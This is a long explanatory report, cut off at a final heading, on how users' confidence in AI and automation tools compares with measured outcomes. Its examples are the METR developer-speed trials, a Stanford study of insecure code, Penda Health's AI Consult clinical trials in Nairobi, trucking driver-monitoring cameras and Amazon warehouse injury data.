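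The slowdown was measured on projects that averaged more than a million lines of code, where the developers had far more context than the AI. Becker and colleagues caution that AI could save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The choice of tasks may also have hidden some of AI's benefit. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

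### When users refuse to work without the tool

This problem grew much worse in METR's second experiment, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with a range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Neither result rules out a slowdown, and METR considers the data unreliable.

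More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred some people. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and struggled to say how long any single task had taken.

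METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit, since the missing people and tasks are those for which developers expected AI to help most. It also thinks AI probably had a better effect on developers' speed by early 2026 than the first trial had found. The 19 percent slowdown therefore applies to early 2025, and the belief that AI saves time may since have become true for many developers. But developers hold that belief so strongly that it has become harder to test. A safety trial would have the same problem if site managers trusted their cameras so much that they refused to be in the comparison group.

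In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. On three questions about the value of their work, the median gains ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. They retrospectively put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. Both results can be right, because the survey respondents were different people and were judging value instead of speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the trial's developers had been. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

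### Confidence in insecure code

An older experiment at Stanford University measured whether code would resist an attack, which is closer to safety. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, most of them students, short programming tasks in which security mistakes were easy to make, such as encrypting a message or opening files only from a permitted folder. They randomly assigned 33 people to use an assistant based on Codex, an early coding model from OpenAI, and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web.

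The group with the assistant wrote secure answers less often on four of the five tasks that the researchers analysed. On the encryption task, 21 percent of people with the assistant wrote secure answers, compared with 43 percent of those without it. On the folder task, the figures were 12 and 29 percent. Yet on all five tasks, the group with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than the other group did. On the folder task, people who had written insecure answers also trusted the assistant more, giving it an average score of 4.0, compared with 1.5 among the few who had written secure ones.

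The evidence that the assistant made code less secure is weaker than the paper's abstract implies when it calls the code "significantly less secure". On a task about signing messages, one of the 33 people with the assistant wrote a secure answer, compared with three of the 14 without it. The paper's chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.039 for this difference, but the test is unreliable with such small counts. Fisher's exact test is more suitable and gives 0.07. When Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and allowed for experience, the people with the assistant had about half the odds of writing a secure answer, with a p-value of 0.056.

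Participants could run their programs to see whether they worked, but nothing showed them whether an attacker could break in. One participant got a signing function from the assistant, added a missing line, and wrote tests to check that it gave correct results. The participant submitted the function once it passed, but it was insecure. Seeing their programs work may have raised people's confidence without giving them any information about security.

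Later work partly supports the Stanford result. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people who used AI suggestions introduced only about 10 percent more security bugs into C code. Perry and colleagues had also found no clear difference in security on their own C task. The same paper cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions from an assistant had fallen from 37 to 27 percent, so the tools were already improving.

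A more recent experiment suggests that people who code without AI are overconfident too. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), participants did two tasks, one on encrypted connections in Java and the other on OAuth, a standard for giving an app limited access to an online account. Nobody produced a fully secure solution to either task, with or without AI, yet most were confident in their code. Three people without AI and one with it acknowledged that their Java solution was insecure. For OAuth, five people without AI and two with it did so. These differences are in the same direction as the Stanford result, but the counts are too small to show that AI made people more confident.

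*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports interviews with 15 professional engineers and observations of them at work. It concludes that assistants still tend to leave out security protections unless asked for them. The study had no comparison group of engineers working without an assistant, so it can't show whether they would have remembered the protections themselves. The 2022 error rates came from Codex, which is long obsolete, so they are weak evidence about current assistants. The finding that has held up best is that people are bad at judging the security of their own code, whether or not an AI helped write it.

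### An advice tool in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised practice but is not a doctor. Penda built a tool called AI Consult to catch the officers' mistakes while the patient is still there. When an officer moves from one part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis, to the next, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which returns one of three colours. Green means the model found no problem. Yellow shows a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red brings up a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer still makes every decision.

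*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers the tool's introduction at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly chose half of the officers at each clinic to receive the tool. After some officers left the company, 57 had the tool and 49 did not. Officers in the two groups shared buildings and managers, so differences between clinics could not easily distort the comparison. The two groups' visits add up to 39,579, but the abstract gives 39,849, apparently by mistake.

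To count errors, the researchers had 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, review the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians did not know that the study concerned a tool or which officers had it. They scored the patient's history, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. When two physicians scored the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement beyond chance was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Because the physicians didn't know which group each visit came from, this disagreement is more likely to have obscured a real difference between the groups than to have created a false one.

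OpenAI, which had a commercial interest in the result, funded the study, selected the physicians, and helped to analyse and report it. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI.

### Five results from the same clinics

| Measure | With AI Consult | Without | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with a diagnostic error, as rated by physicians | about 29% | about 35% | 16% fewer (95% range 7% to 24%) |
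| Visits with a treatment error, as rated by physicians | about 49% | about 57% | 13% fewer (7% to 18%) |
| Officers who said the tool improved their care | all 36 who replied | no tool to rate | none |
| Patients not feeling better eight days later | 3.8% | 4.3% | p = 0.23 |
| Patient-safety reports | 7 | 5 | p = 0.77 |

The error rates cover the main period, which began on 1 March, and follow from the paper's estimates of how many visits it took to avoid one error. Physicians also found 32 percent fewer errors in history-taking and 10 percent fewer in the choice of tests.

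These ratings are a surrogate measure, because the physicians judged notes without seeing the patients. By the end of the study, officers with the tool were typically writing 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 in the other group. An officer who asked the right question but did not record the answer could have scored poorly for history-taking, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping. The treatment results are harder to explain this way, because the record lists the medicines prescribed.

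The officers' opinions pointed in the same direction as the ratings. Three quarters of the 36 officers with the tool who replied said its effect on their care was substantial. Another 21 did not reply and may have been less enthusiastic. Korom and colleagues also asked both groups how the electronic record system as a whole affected their care, and the officers with AI Consult gave the system better ratings (p = 0.046). That comparison is more useful than the unanimous praise because it includes officers who used the same system without the tool. Neither result shows whether the officers could judge the size of the effect. The survey was anonymous, so nobody could compare an officer's opinion with that officer's error rate.

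Patients reported no clear difference. Only about 39 percent of visits had follow-up data, and a difference of half a percentage point was too small for the study to detect. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who the physicians judged had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9 percent) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3 percent). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed.

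Staff filed 12 patient-safety reports, which cover both harm and near misses. Five were about patients of officers without the tool, and seven were about patients of officers with it. If both groups had the same number of visits and the tool made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 5 would occur 77 percent of the time. The counts are compatible with effects ranging from a 62 percent fall in the rate of reports to a rise of more than fivefold. The group with the tool also had 8 percent more visits, so slightly more reports would be expected from that group even if the tool made no difference.

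Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Even if staff had reported every such case, finding none in 20,589 visits would still allow a true rate of up to about one in 6,900. One patient died in each group. In both cases the software had produced red alerts that might have helped. The officer in the group without the tool could not see them, and the other death came early in the study, when the alerts did not always appear on screen.

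### A larger question for a randomised trial

A second study, with less involvement from OpenAI, began four days after the first ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

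The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. Research assistants telephoned the patients, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed each possible failure without knowing which group it came from. Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) whose officers did not.

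The raw count of treatment failures was higher with the tool, but after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower, with a range from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher (p = 0.13). The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw totals will partly reflect where the officers worked. Still, an estimate that changes direction after adjustment is not a firm basis for claiming a benefit. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but does not mention the higher raw count.

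The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 percent to 1 percent, but not a smaller reduction. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told the broadcaster that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, at 14 with the tool and 17 without. The tool is described as safe in the abstract, but the discussion section includes the caveat that the trial could not rule out rare harms.

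As in the first study, the notes improved. The panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. Counts of specific decisions were less encouraging. Among patients with a fever, 42 percent received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial also found no clear difference in the diagnosis or treatment of high blood pressure, or in the diagnosis of malnutrition in children.

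Two features of the trial may have hidden part of any benefit. Many officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult in the first study. Officers appeared to learn from it in that study, as the share of their visits that began with a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent. Officers in the trial also often disregarded advice. In a sample of 1,000 visits with red alerts, they followed the advice fully in 20 percent, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The panel considered 72 percent of these decisions unjustified.

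### What users could see for themselves

Opinion agreed with measurement most closely when users judged something they could observe directly. In the first Penda study, officers rated about an eighth of the tool's responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 94.5 percent of those ratings were favourable. In the later trial, the panel of physicians judged 92 percent of the red alerts it reviewed to be safe and appropriate. Officers' ratings also reflected the tool's faults. About 13 percent were thumbs-down in the first two weeks, while Penda was still correcting the model's instructions, and between 4 and 7 percent in later weeks. An officer can check advice against the patient in the room, much as a developer can see how long a task took.

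Clinical officers liked the tool but did not always act on its advice. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* drew on 42 Penda staff and records of their use of an earlier version in 2024. According to Agweyu and colleagues, the officers saw it as an aid that made their work more thorough. That version gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. Korom and colleagues report that officers used it in about 60 percent of visits and often ignored correct advice.

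In the first month of the first study, officers with the tool left serious alerts unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, almost the same rate as the software would have recorded for their colleagues without it. The reduction in treatment errors was only 4 percent, which could have been chance. Penda's managers then showed each officer with the tool their own rate of unresolved alerts and how it compared with their peers'. Officers could not have gathered this information alone, and many were surprised by it. With coaching and faster software, the rate fell to about 20 percent, and the reduction in treatment errors in the main period was 13 percent. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. The officers were surveyed only after this feedback, so their favourable opinions don't show that they could have judged the tool unaided.

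METR's developers had no such feedback about how much AI sped them up or slowed them down, and the Stanford participants had none about the security of their code. Penda's officers had little feedback about whether their patients recovered. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer there, told the broadcaster about a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose. The tool prompted her to check his heart, she heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital defect. She has good reason to credit the tool with that diagnosis. But officers in the trial averaged about 90 patients each, of whom around two had a treatment failure. If the tool prevented 23 percent of failures, that would be less than half a failure per officer over the whole trial, far too small a difference for anyone to notice.

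## Driver-monitoring cameras in trucks and mines

Truck drivers crash too rarely to judge from experience whether an AI tool prevents crashes. *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (Hickman and Hanowski, 2010) reports that drivers at two American trucking companies reported an average of fewer than 0.3 crashes each over the previous three years. Most of the evidence about the cameras consists of their own counts of much more frequent events, such as drowsiness and phone use.

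A typical system has a small camera on the dashboard or windscreen, pointed at the driver. It uses infrared light to capture the eyes at night and through most sunglasses. Software estimates how far the eyelids are open, where the driver is looking and whether the driver is holding a phone. Guardian, which the Australian company Seeing Machines makes for commercial vehicles, sounds an alarm and shakes the seat when it detects fatigue or distraction. According to Seeing Machines' *Importance of real time in cab and external feedback in managing fatigue* (2025), staff at a monitoring centre also review events around the clock and notify the driver's manager, who can tell the driver to take a break.

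Other systems save clips for coaching, in which a manager and driver watch them together and discuss what went wrong. False alarms can be a problem. *Semantically-Enhanced Feature Extraction with CLIP and Transformer Networks for Driver Fatigue Detection* used clips from 4,851 vehicles at a large logistics company. The company's cameras reacted to yawning and frequent eye closure and had a high false alarm rate.

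### A 73 percent fall in crashes

Samsara (2025), an American company that sells fleet cameras, reports that large fleets using its full AI package had a 73 percent lower crash rate after 30 months. The package combines cameras facing the road and the driver, in-cab alerts and coaching. Samsara also gave the figure to legislators in New Mexico. Two strengths of the figure are that it measures crashes instead of alerts and that it is calculated per mile driven.

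However, the baseline is the customers' first full month on the platform, and there is no comparison group of fleets without the system. If fleets bought the cameras after a bad run of crashes, regression to the mean would have lowered their rates anyway. In its full report, Samsara says its analysis of crashes and time on the platform shows "association, not causation". It compares the 73 percent with a 37 percent fall among all its customers with at least 175 vehicles, but those fleets used Samsara too. Fleets that pay for the full package may also spend more on training and maintenance.

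Customers leaving could also have improved the result. Samsara groups its data by months on the platform, and only fleets that joined early and stayed could have reached month 30. Suppose twenty fleets drive the same distance, and ten have two crashes per million miles while the other ten have six. The average in the first month is four. If the ten more dangerous fleets cancel before month 30, the average drops to two, even though no fleet has become safer. Samsara's figure avoids this problem only if it compares the same fleets at both points. The web page also omits total crashes and miles, so readers can't calculate how much of the fall could be chance.

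Samsara's figures for government safety scores have a more obvious selection problem. The 43 percent improvement in the score for unsafe driving applies to "improving customers", which apparently leaves out fleets whose scores got worse.

Claims from one rival, Motive, vary widely. Work Truck reports that Motive's customers cut collisions by 80 percent on average, while Motive's earlier research found a 22 percent reduction from cameras with frequent coaching. For a later report on the benefits of its products, Motive surveyed 351 current customers, so the sample excluded anyone who had tried the cameras and cancelled.

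### Recording before alerting

Before a fleet installs cameras, nobody counts how often its drivers close their eyes, so recorded events would jump on installation day only because the cameras had started detecting them. Researchers therefore run the system silently at first. The camera records events, but the driver gets no alerts and the manager sees no clips. When the alerts start, researchers can compare two periods in which the same device used the same definition of an event.

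A silent baseline, when the camera records but doesn't alert the driver, is a fairer comparison than a customer's first month, when alerts and coaching may already be running. It doesn't remove the effects of new routes, new drivers or other safety measures, and drivers still know that the camera is there. It also means that the system records drivers falling asleep but doesn't wake them.

Three field studies show what this method can achieve. Hickman and Hanowski of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute also published theirs as a journal paper in 2011. *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) added a comparison group. The third, a 2017 study of Guardian in Australia by Michael Fitzharris and colleagues, still features in Seeing Machines' marketing.

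| Study | Fleet and design | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hickman and Hanowski | 100 trucks at two US companies; 4 silent weeks, then 13 with a warning light and coaching | Risky-driving events per 10,000 miles | 38% lower at one company, 52% at the other |
| Australian study of Guardian | 342 trucks at one company over about five years; silent, then alarms, then alarms plus calls to the company | Fatigue events per hour driven | 66% lower with alarms, 94% with calls as well |
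| Bell and colleagues | 315 vehicles at 20 US sites, 2012 to 2014; some sites had cameras but no individual feedback | Share of sampled clips showing serious risk | Lights alone no clear benefit; coaching plus lights better |

The two American studies tested older technology. Their recorders saved a clip when the vehicle braked or swerved hard, and the vendors' staff, not AI, identified what the driver had done.

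The percentages make Hickman and Hanowski's results look more certain than they are. They tested only for a fall, and the usual two-sided test would double their p-values to between 0.06 and 0.1. The two companies' trucks had three collisions in 454,000 miles during the silent weeks and four in 1.79 million miles afterwards. The later rate is much lower, but even if the underlying rate had not changed, at least three of the seven collisions would fall in the silent weeks about 15 percent of the time.

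The Australian study has far more data, but its silent baseline came from only 16 trucks. Based on the published rates, these trucks averaged about 38 kilometres an hour in the silent period, compared with 73 for all trucks over the whole study, so the later driving probably included many more highway trips. Restricting the analysis to the same 16 trucks gave similar reductions, though their drivers and routes could still have changed. The company also introduced new guidance on fatigue around the start of the study. Seeing Machines paid for the research, its staff verified the fatigue events, and one of the researchers had become its chief scientific officer for human factors.

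*Real-time feedback reduces the incidence of fatigue events in heavy vehicle fleets* (Lenné and Fitzharris, 2016), an earlier study of the same device, found a similar reduction, of 93 percent. It followed 49 trucks at three South African companies for five months.

### The alert and the manager

In the Australian study, fatigue events were 83 percent lower with alarms and calls to the company than with alarms alone. But the alarm-only period always came first, so any other improvement over those years would also have made the calls look more effective.

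Bell and colleagues separated the effects of warning lights and coaching more carefully. Some sites received lights first and coaching plus lights later, and others received them in the opposite order. At sites that started with lights alone, 7.5 percent of clips showed serious risk, such as texting or running a stop sign. With coaching added, the figure across all the sites that received feedback was 6.0 percent, down from 10.5 percent in the silent period. At the comparison sites, where drivers saw only a weekly graph of the whole site's performance, the figure also fell, from 12.6 to 9.8 percent. A simple before-and-after study would have credited the lights with a large improvement, even though risk also fell substantially at sites without them.

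Coaching plus lights cut the odds of a serious clip by 48 percent relative to the comparison sites, with a range from 18 to 67 percent. The paper's raw counts imply a smaller reduction of about 28 percent. The model allowed for repeated clips from the same vehicle, but that adjustment would not usually change the estimate so much, so the benefit may be smaller than published. The estimate for lights alone was a 14 percent reduction, with a range that included both a halving and a substantial increase.

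The alarm in Australia and the lights in America may have had different effects because drivers already know when they have braked hard, but may need an alarm to wake them when their eyes have closed.

Hickman and Hanowski concluded that coaching with video worked better than the light alone, but their evidence is weak. At one company, events fell by 42 percent among the 13 coached drivers and by 34 percent among the other 23. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but chance could explain the difference between the two. Managers also chose drivers with more severe events for coaching, so those drivers had more room to improve.

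Coaching drivers promptly may help. Truck Drivers US's *How Effective Are In-Cab Monitoring and Coaching Systems?* describes a later Virginia Tech study in which coaching worked better when it took place within a week of the event. In Hickman and Hanowski's study, the average delay before coaching was 5.8 days at one company and 10.1 at the other. Software can now respond much sooner, and FleetOwner's *Netradyne unveils AI platform to improve fleet safety and operations* (2026) reports on AI agents that automate coaching. However, the older studies tested conversations with a human supervisor, who could also discipline the driver or change the schedule.

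Knowing that a monitor is active may also change how people drive. Wolkow, Rajaratnam and colleagues (2020) tested a wrist-worn drowsiness detector on heavy-vehicle drivers in Malaysia (*The impact of heart rate-based drowsiness monitoring on adverse driving events*). The rate of harsh braking was 52 percent lower when the device gave warnings than when it ran silently. But the device detected only about 6 percent of the driving events it was meant to predict, so accurate warnings are unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

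### When the camera keeps the score

All three camera studies measured the monitoring system's effect using events recorded by the system itself. This is a serious weakness, because drivers can reduce the number of recorded events without driving more safely.

At the short-haul company in Hickman and Hanowski's study, drivers blocked the driver-facing camera in two recorded events during the four silent weeks, before managers could watch the clips. In the 13 weeks when managers could watch them, drivers blocked it in 276 events, more than twice the 117 that counted towards the result for that period. With the camera covered, analysts could still see a truck following too closely, but not a phone or an unfastened seat belt.

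The company's 52 percent reduction came entirely from events in which the driver wore no seat belt. These fell from 3.0 to 0.5 per 10,000 miles, while all other events rose from 1.0 to 1.4. Managers had sent out reminders about belts, so some drivers probably did start wearing them, but the covered cameras make it impossible to tell how many. Wearing a belt would protect a driver in a crash without making a crash less likely.

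Drivers can also learn to avoid triggering the recorder. If it saves clips only after harsh movements, someone who brakes gently while texting will appear in fewer clips. The vendor in Bell and colleagues' study normally adjusted the sensitivity over time to keep a steady supply of clips. For the research, it kept a second trigger at a fixed setting and randomly sampled one of the resulting clips per vehicle per day. Measuring the share of these clips that showed serious risk, rather than the number of clips, reduced the problem. Obstructed views still made 16 percent of the clips unusable. The analysis also left out collisions, which the vendor would not score because of liability concerns.

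There is good evidence that drowsiness alarms identify dangerous moments. NRMA, an Australian motoring organisation, reports a test in which a single Guardian alarm was associated with a 27-fold increase in the likelihood of a near-crash within five minutes. That result supports waking the driver, but it doesn't show how many crashes a fleet avoids when its alarm count falls by 94 percent, especially if some of the fall comes from changes in routes or in what the camera can see.

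Counts of unsafe driving can be badly misleading when fleets do different work. Samsara's mining, oil and gas customers had 106 percent more crashes per mile than average, even though Samsara recorded 8 percent fewer harsh manoeuvres, 7 percent less speeding and 37 percent less phone use among them. The company suggests that rough, remote roads explain the crashes. None of the three camera studies took place in a mine, and the closest evidence comes from the 163 oil-and-gas pickups in Bell and colleagues' study.

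Independent research on newer cameras is still at an early stage. In June 2026, the American Transportation Research Institute, which studies the trucking industry, was recruiting fleets for a study of driver-facing cameras (Lockridge, *ATRI Wants Motor Carriers for Driver-Facing Camera Study*, 2026). The study will collect safety figures from before and after the cameras are installed, according to FleetOwner's *ATRI launches study to assess safety benefits of driver-facing cameras* (2026). Unless it also collects figures from similar fleets without cameras, it will have the same main weakness as Samsara's claim.

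### What drivers say about the cameras

Drivers' opinions depend partly on whether they are thinking about fatigue or surveillance. PowerTorque's *Serious Safety Challenges* describes interviews with 80 employees of 12 Australian freight and bus companies, including owners, safety staff and drivers. They saw fatigue and distraction detection as a potential game changer. In the United States, CCJ's *Adoption of dual-facing dash cams outpacing forward only* reports that drivers have seen cameras as an invasion of privacy and as "big brother" watching over their shoulder.

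Hickman and Hanowski collected opinions and event data from the same two companies, but only 22 drivers returned the final questionnaire. Privacy was one of the drivers' main complaints, partly because the recorder could still switch on while they rested in the sleeper berth. All four managers who replied said they would recommend the system.

Drivers at both companies said the programme had made them moderately safer, with average scores of 7.2 and 7.1 out of 9. Their overall ratings of the programme differed more. Drivers gave it 7.4 at the long-haul company, where managers had a good relationship with them and usually followed the coaching instructions. Drivers at the short-haul company gave it 5.9, and coached drivers there had said in an earlier questionnaire that they were very unlikely to use what they had learned. Yet recorded events fell more at the short-haul company. Its drivers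 may have improved despite disliking the coaching, but unlike the long-haul drivers, they also covered the cameras, which may have reduced the number of events recorded.

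## Robots and injuries in Amazon's warehouses

Warehouse robots change the work people do, so they can prevent some injuries and cause others. Amazon's American warehouses are a well-documented example, because employers must send OSHA yearly injury figures for any warehouse with 20 or more workers, and OSHA publishes them. Amazon and its critics use many of the same records but disagree about whether robots made the work safer.

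### When the shelf comes to the worker

In a traditional warehouse, workers called pickers walk the aisles to collect the items in customers' orders. After buying the robot maker Kiva in 2012, Amazon began using low, flat robots that drive under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a picker at a workstation. This eliminated most of the walking, and machines also took over much of the heavy lifting.

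Pickers who don't have to walk can handle more items. Carrier Management (2020) reports that workers were expected to scan about 100 items an hour at traditional sites and up to 400 at robotic ones. Pickers at robotic sites therefore repeat the same reach and twist far more often, without walking to vary their movement. Kathleen Fagan, a medical officer at OSHA, warned that injuries would increase if robots moved products faster and workers had to keep up.

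Most of Amazon's warehouse robotics is older automation. The drive units navigate by reading codes on the floor, according to GeekWire, and people still decide how to pick up each item. AI matters more in the robotic arms, which use cameras and trained models to choose a grip. By October 2026 Amazon had more than a million robots but only a few thousand arms, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. An arm called Vulcan takes items from the highest and lowest shelves, which could spare pickers from climbing ladders. In early 2025 it succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, but these exclude about 19 percent of requests, which went back to people because the software couldn't plan the pick. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) announced another system with several coordinated arms, which Amazon had stopped using by February 2026.

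The published comparisons of robotic and traditional warehouses cover 2016 to 2022, so they mainly measure the effect of robots that move shelves. They are weak evidence about the newer robotic arms.

Software that tracks workers may affect injuries as much as the robots do. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon workers, describes how warehouses set productivity targets and use data from each worker's handheld device to check whether workers meet them. A company could install robots without raising its targets, but Amazon did both, so injuries at its robotic sites reflect both changes.

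### Opposite results from one company

The first large comparison came from Reveal, a publication of the Center for Investigative Reporting, which obtained internal records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses. Engadget reports that the rate of serious injuries between 2016 and 2019 was 50 percent higher at sites with robots. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found a similar gap in 2019. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, reports that the coalition counted 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites, 54 percent more than at other sites.

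By contrast, Amazon's own figures for 2022 show that the rate of recordable injuries was 15 percent lower at robotic sites than at non-robotic ones, and the rate of injuries causing time away from work was 18 percent lower (Retail Brew, 2023). Amazon presented the lower rates as a sign that robots were making its warehouses safer.

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) found in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* that robots were associated with 40 percent fewer severe injuries and 77 percent more non-severe ones. The data came from more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

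| Source | Years | Injuries counted | Robotic sites compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal, in Engadget | 2016 to 2019 | "Serious" | 50% higher |
| Strategic Organizing Center, in OnLabor | 2019 | "Serious" | 54% higher |
| Amazon, in Retail Brew | 2022 | All recordable | 15% lower |
| Amazon, in Retail Brew | 2022 | Lost-time | 18% lower |
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016 to 2020 | "Severe" | 40% lower |
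| Burtch and colleagues | 2016 to 2020 | "Non-severe" | 77% higher |

Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses* (2020) points out that Reveal's numbers are correlational. Amazon's numbers are correlational too. The company chose which buildings got robots, and those buildings may differ from the others in size, age, staffing and the goods they handle.

Burtch and colleagues attribute the rise in non-severe injuries at least partly to the faster pace at robotic sites. *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, an account of the study from Greenwood's university, George Mason, reports that the increase was especially sharp around Amazon's summer Prime Day sale and the winter holidays. A permanent difference between buildings, such as floor area, would not by itself explain a gap that widens in busy weeks, but new seasonal staff might, if robotic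 sites hire more of them.

### What counts as a serious injury

OSHA's forms divide recordable cases by what happened to the worker afterwards. In a lost-time case, the worker misses at least a day. In a light-duty case, the worker stays on the job with restricted tasks or moves to another role. The remaining cases needed medical treatment but no time off or change in duties.

The disputing parties define serious injuries differently. Amazon describes lost-time injuries as "the most serious injuries". In the account from George Mason University, severe injuries are also those that cause people to miss work, while non-severe ones often lead to light duty. The Strategic Organizing Center, a union coalition, counts both lost-time and light-duty cases as serious. If a picker strains her back and spends six weeks on light duty sticking on labels, her injury is serious by the coalition's definition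 and non-severe by the researchers'. It raises Amazon's recordable rate but not its lost-time rate.

Suppose a warehouse with 1,000 full-time workers installs robots, and its hours stay the same.

| Cases in a year | Before robots | After robots | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost-time | 30 | 18 | 40% lower |
| Light-duty | 25 | 44 | 76% higher |
| Other recordable | 5 | 5 | none |
| All recordable | 60 | 67 | 12% higher |

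Lost-time injuries fell by 40 percent while recordable injuries rose by 12 percent, so the company and a union can truthfully cite opposite trends.

The log fits two very different explanations. The robots may have prevented 12 serious injuries and caused 19 strains. Or they may have prevented no injuries and caused seven strains, while managers found light work for 12 injured people who would previously have stayed at home. Light duty may be good for injured workers, and it keeps their wages coming in, but they have still been injured.

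Something similar happened across Amazon as a whole. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) analysed the company's reports to OSHA for all its American warehouse and delivery sites, with and without robots. The last row of the table below combines the report's counts of days off and days on light duty.

| Per 100 full-time workers | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
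| Lost-time cases | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Light-duty cases | 3.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| All recordable cases | 6.6 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Days off or on light duty | 337 | 430 | 365 | 335 | 293 |

Between 2020 and 2022 the lost-time rate fell by 36 percent while the total rate rose by 5 percent. By 2024 the lost-time rate was less than half its 2020 level, but the total rate was only 9 percent lower. Moving a worker from sick leave to light duty doesn't change the combined number of days spent on either, so that measure is harder to improve through reassignment. It fell by 13 percent over the four years, so there seems to have been a real improvement, though a much smaller one than the drop in the lost-time rate would suggest.

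### How far the definitions explain the conflict

Reveal and Burtch's team studied overlapping years and probably many of the same warehouses. Reveal's gap of 50 percent is close to the union coalition's 54 percent, which suggests that Reveal also counted light-duty cases as serious. If so, both findings could be right, because a large rise in light-duty cases at robotic sites could outweigh a fall in lost-time cases.

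The arithmetic only partly supports this. Amazon's combined rate of lost-time and light-duty cases in 2020 was 5.9 per 100 workers. Cutting the lost-time part by 40 percent and raising the light-duty part by 77 percent gives 7.4, an increase of about 25 percent. The same method gives almost no increase for 2019, because lost-time cases then seem to have made up well over half of the total. The rest of Reveal's gap probably comes from the choice of warehouses or from other differences between robotic and traditional sites. Company-wide rates are a rough guide to the mix of injuries at traditional sites, but light-duty cases there would have to outnumber lost-time cases by more than three to one to produce a 50 percent increase.

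Injury definitions can't explain Amazon's 2022 result either, because the recordable rate includes light-duty cases and was still lower at robotic sites. By 2022 Amazon had opened more robotic buildings and may have improved their workstations, which could have affected the result. The result may also depend on whether the non-robotic group includes sites like the 393 that Amazon moved from the warehousing category to the courier category when it reported its 2021 data. The Strategic Organizing Center saw no discernible change in the work at those sites.

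All three sets of figures can therefore be accurate counts. The split by severity is the most useful evidence about robots because it fits what the machines changed, but it describes conditions only up to 2020. Neither Reveal's 50 percent nor Amazon's 15 percent is a sound estimate of how robots affected total injuries.

### What workers said about the robots

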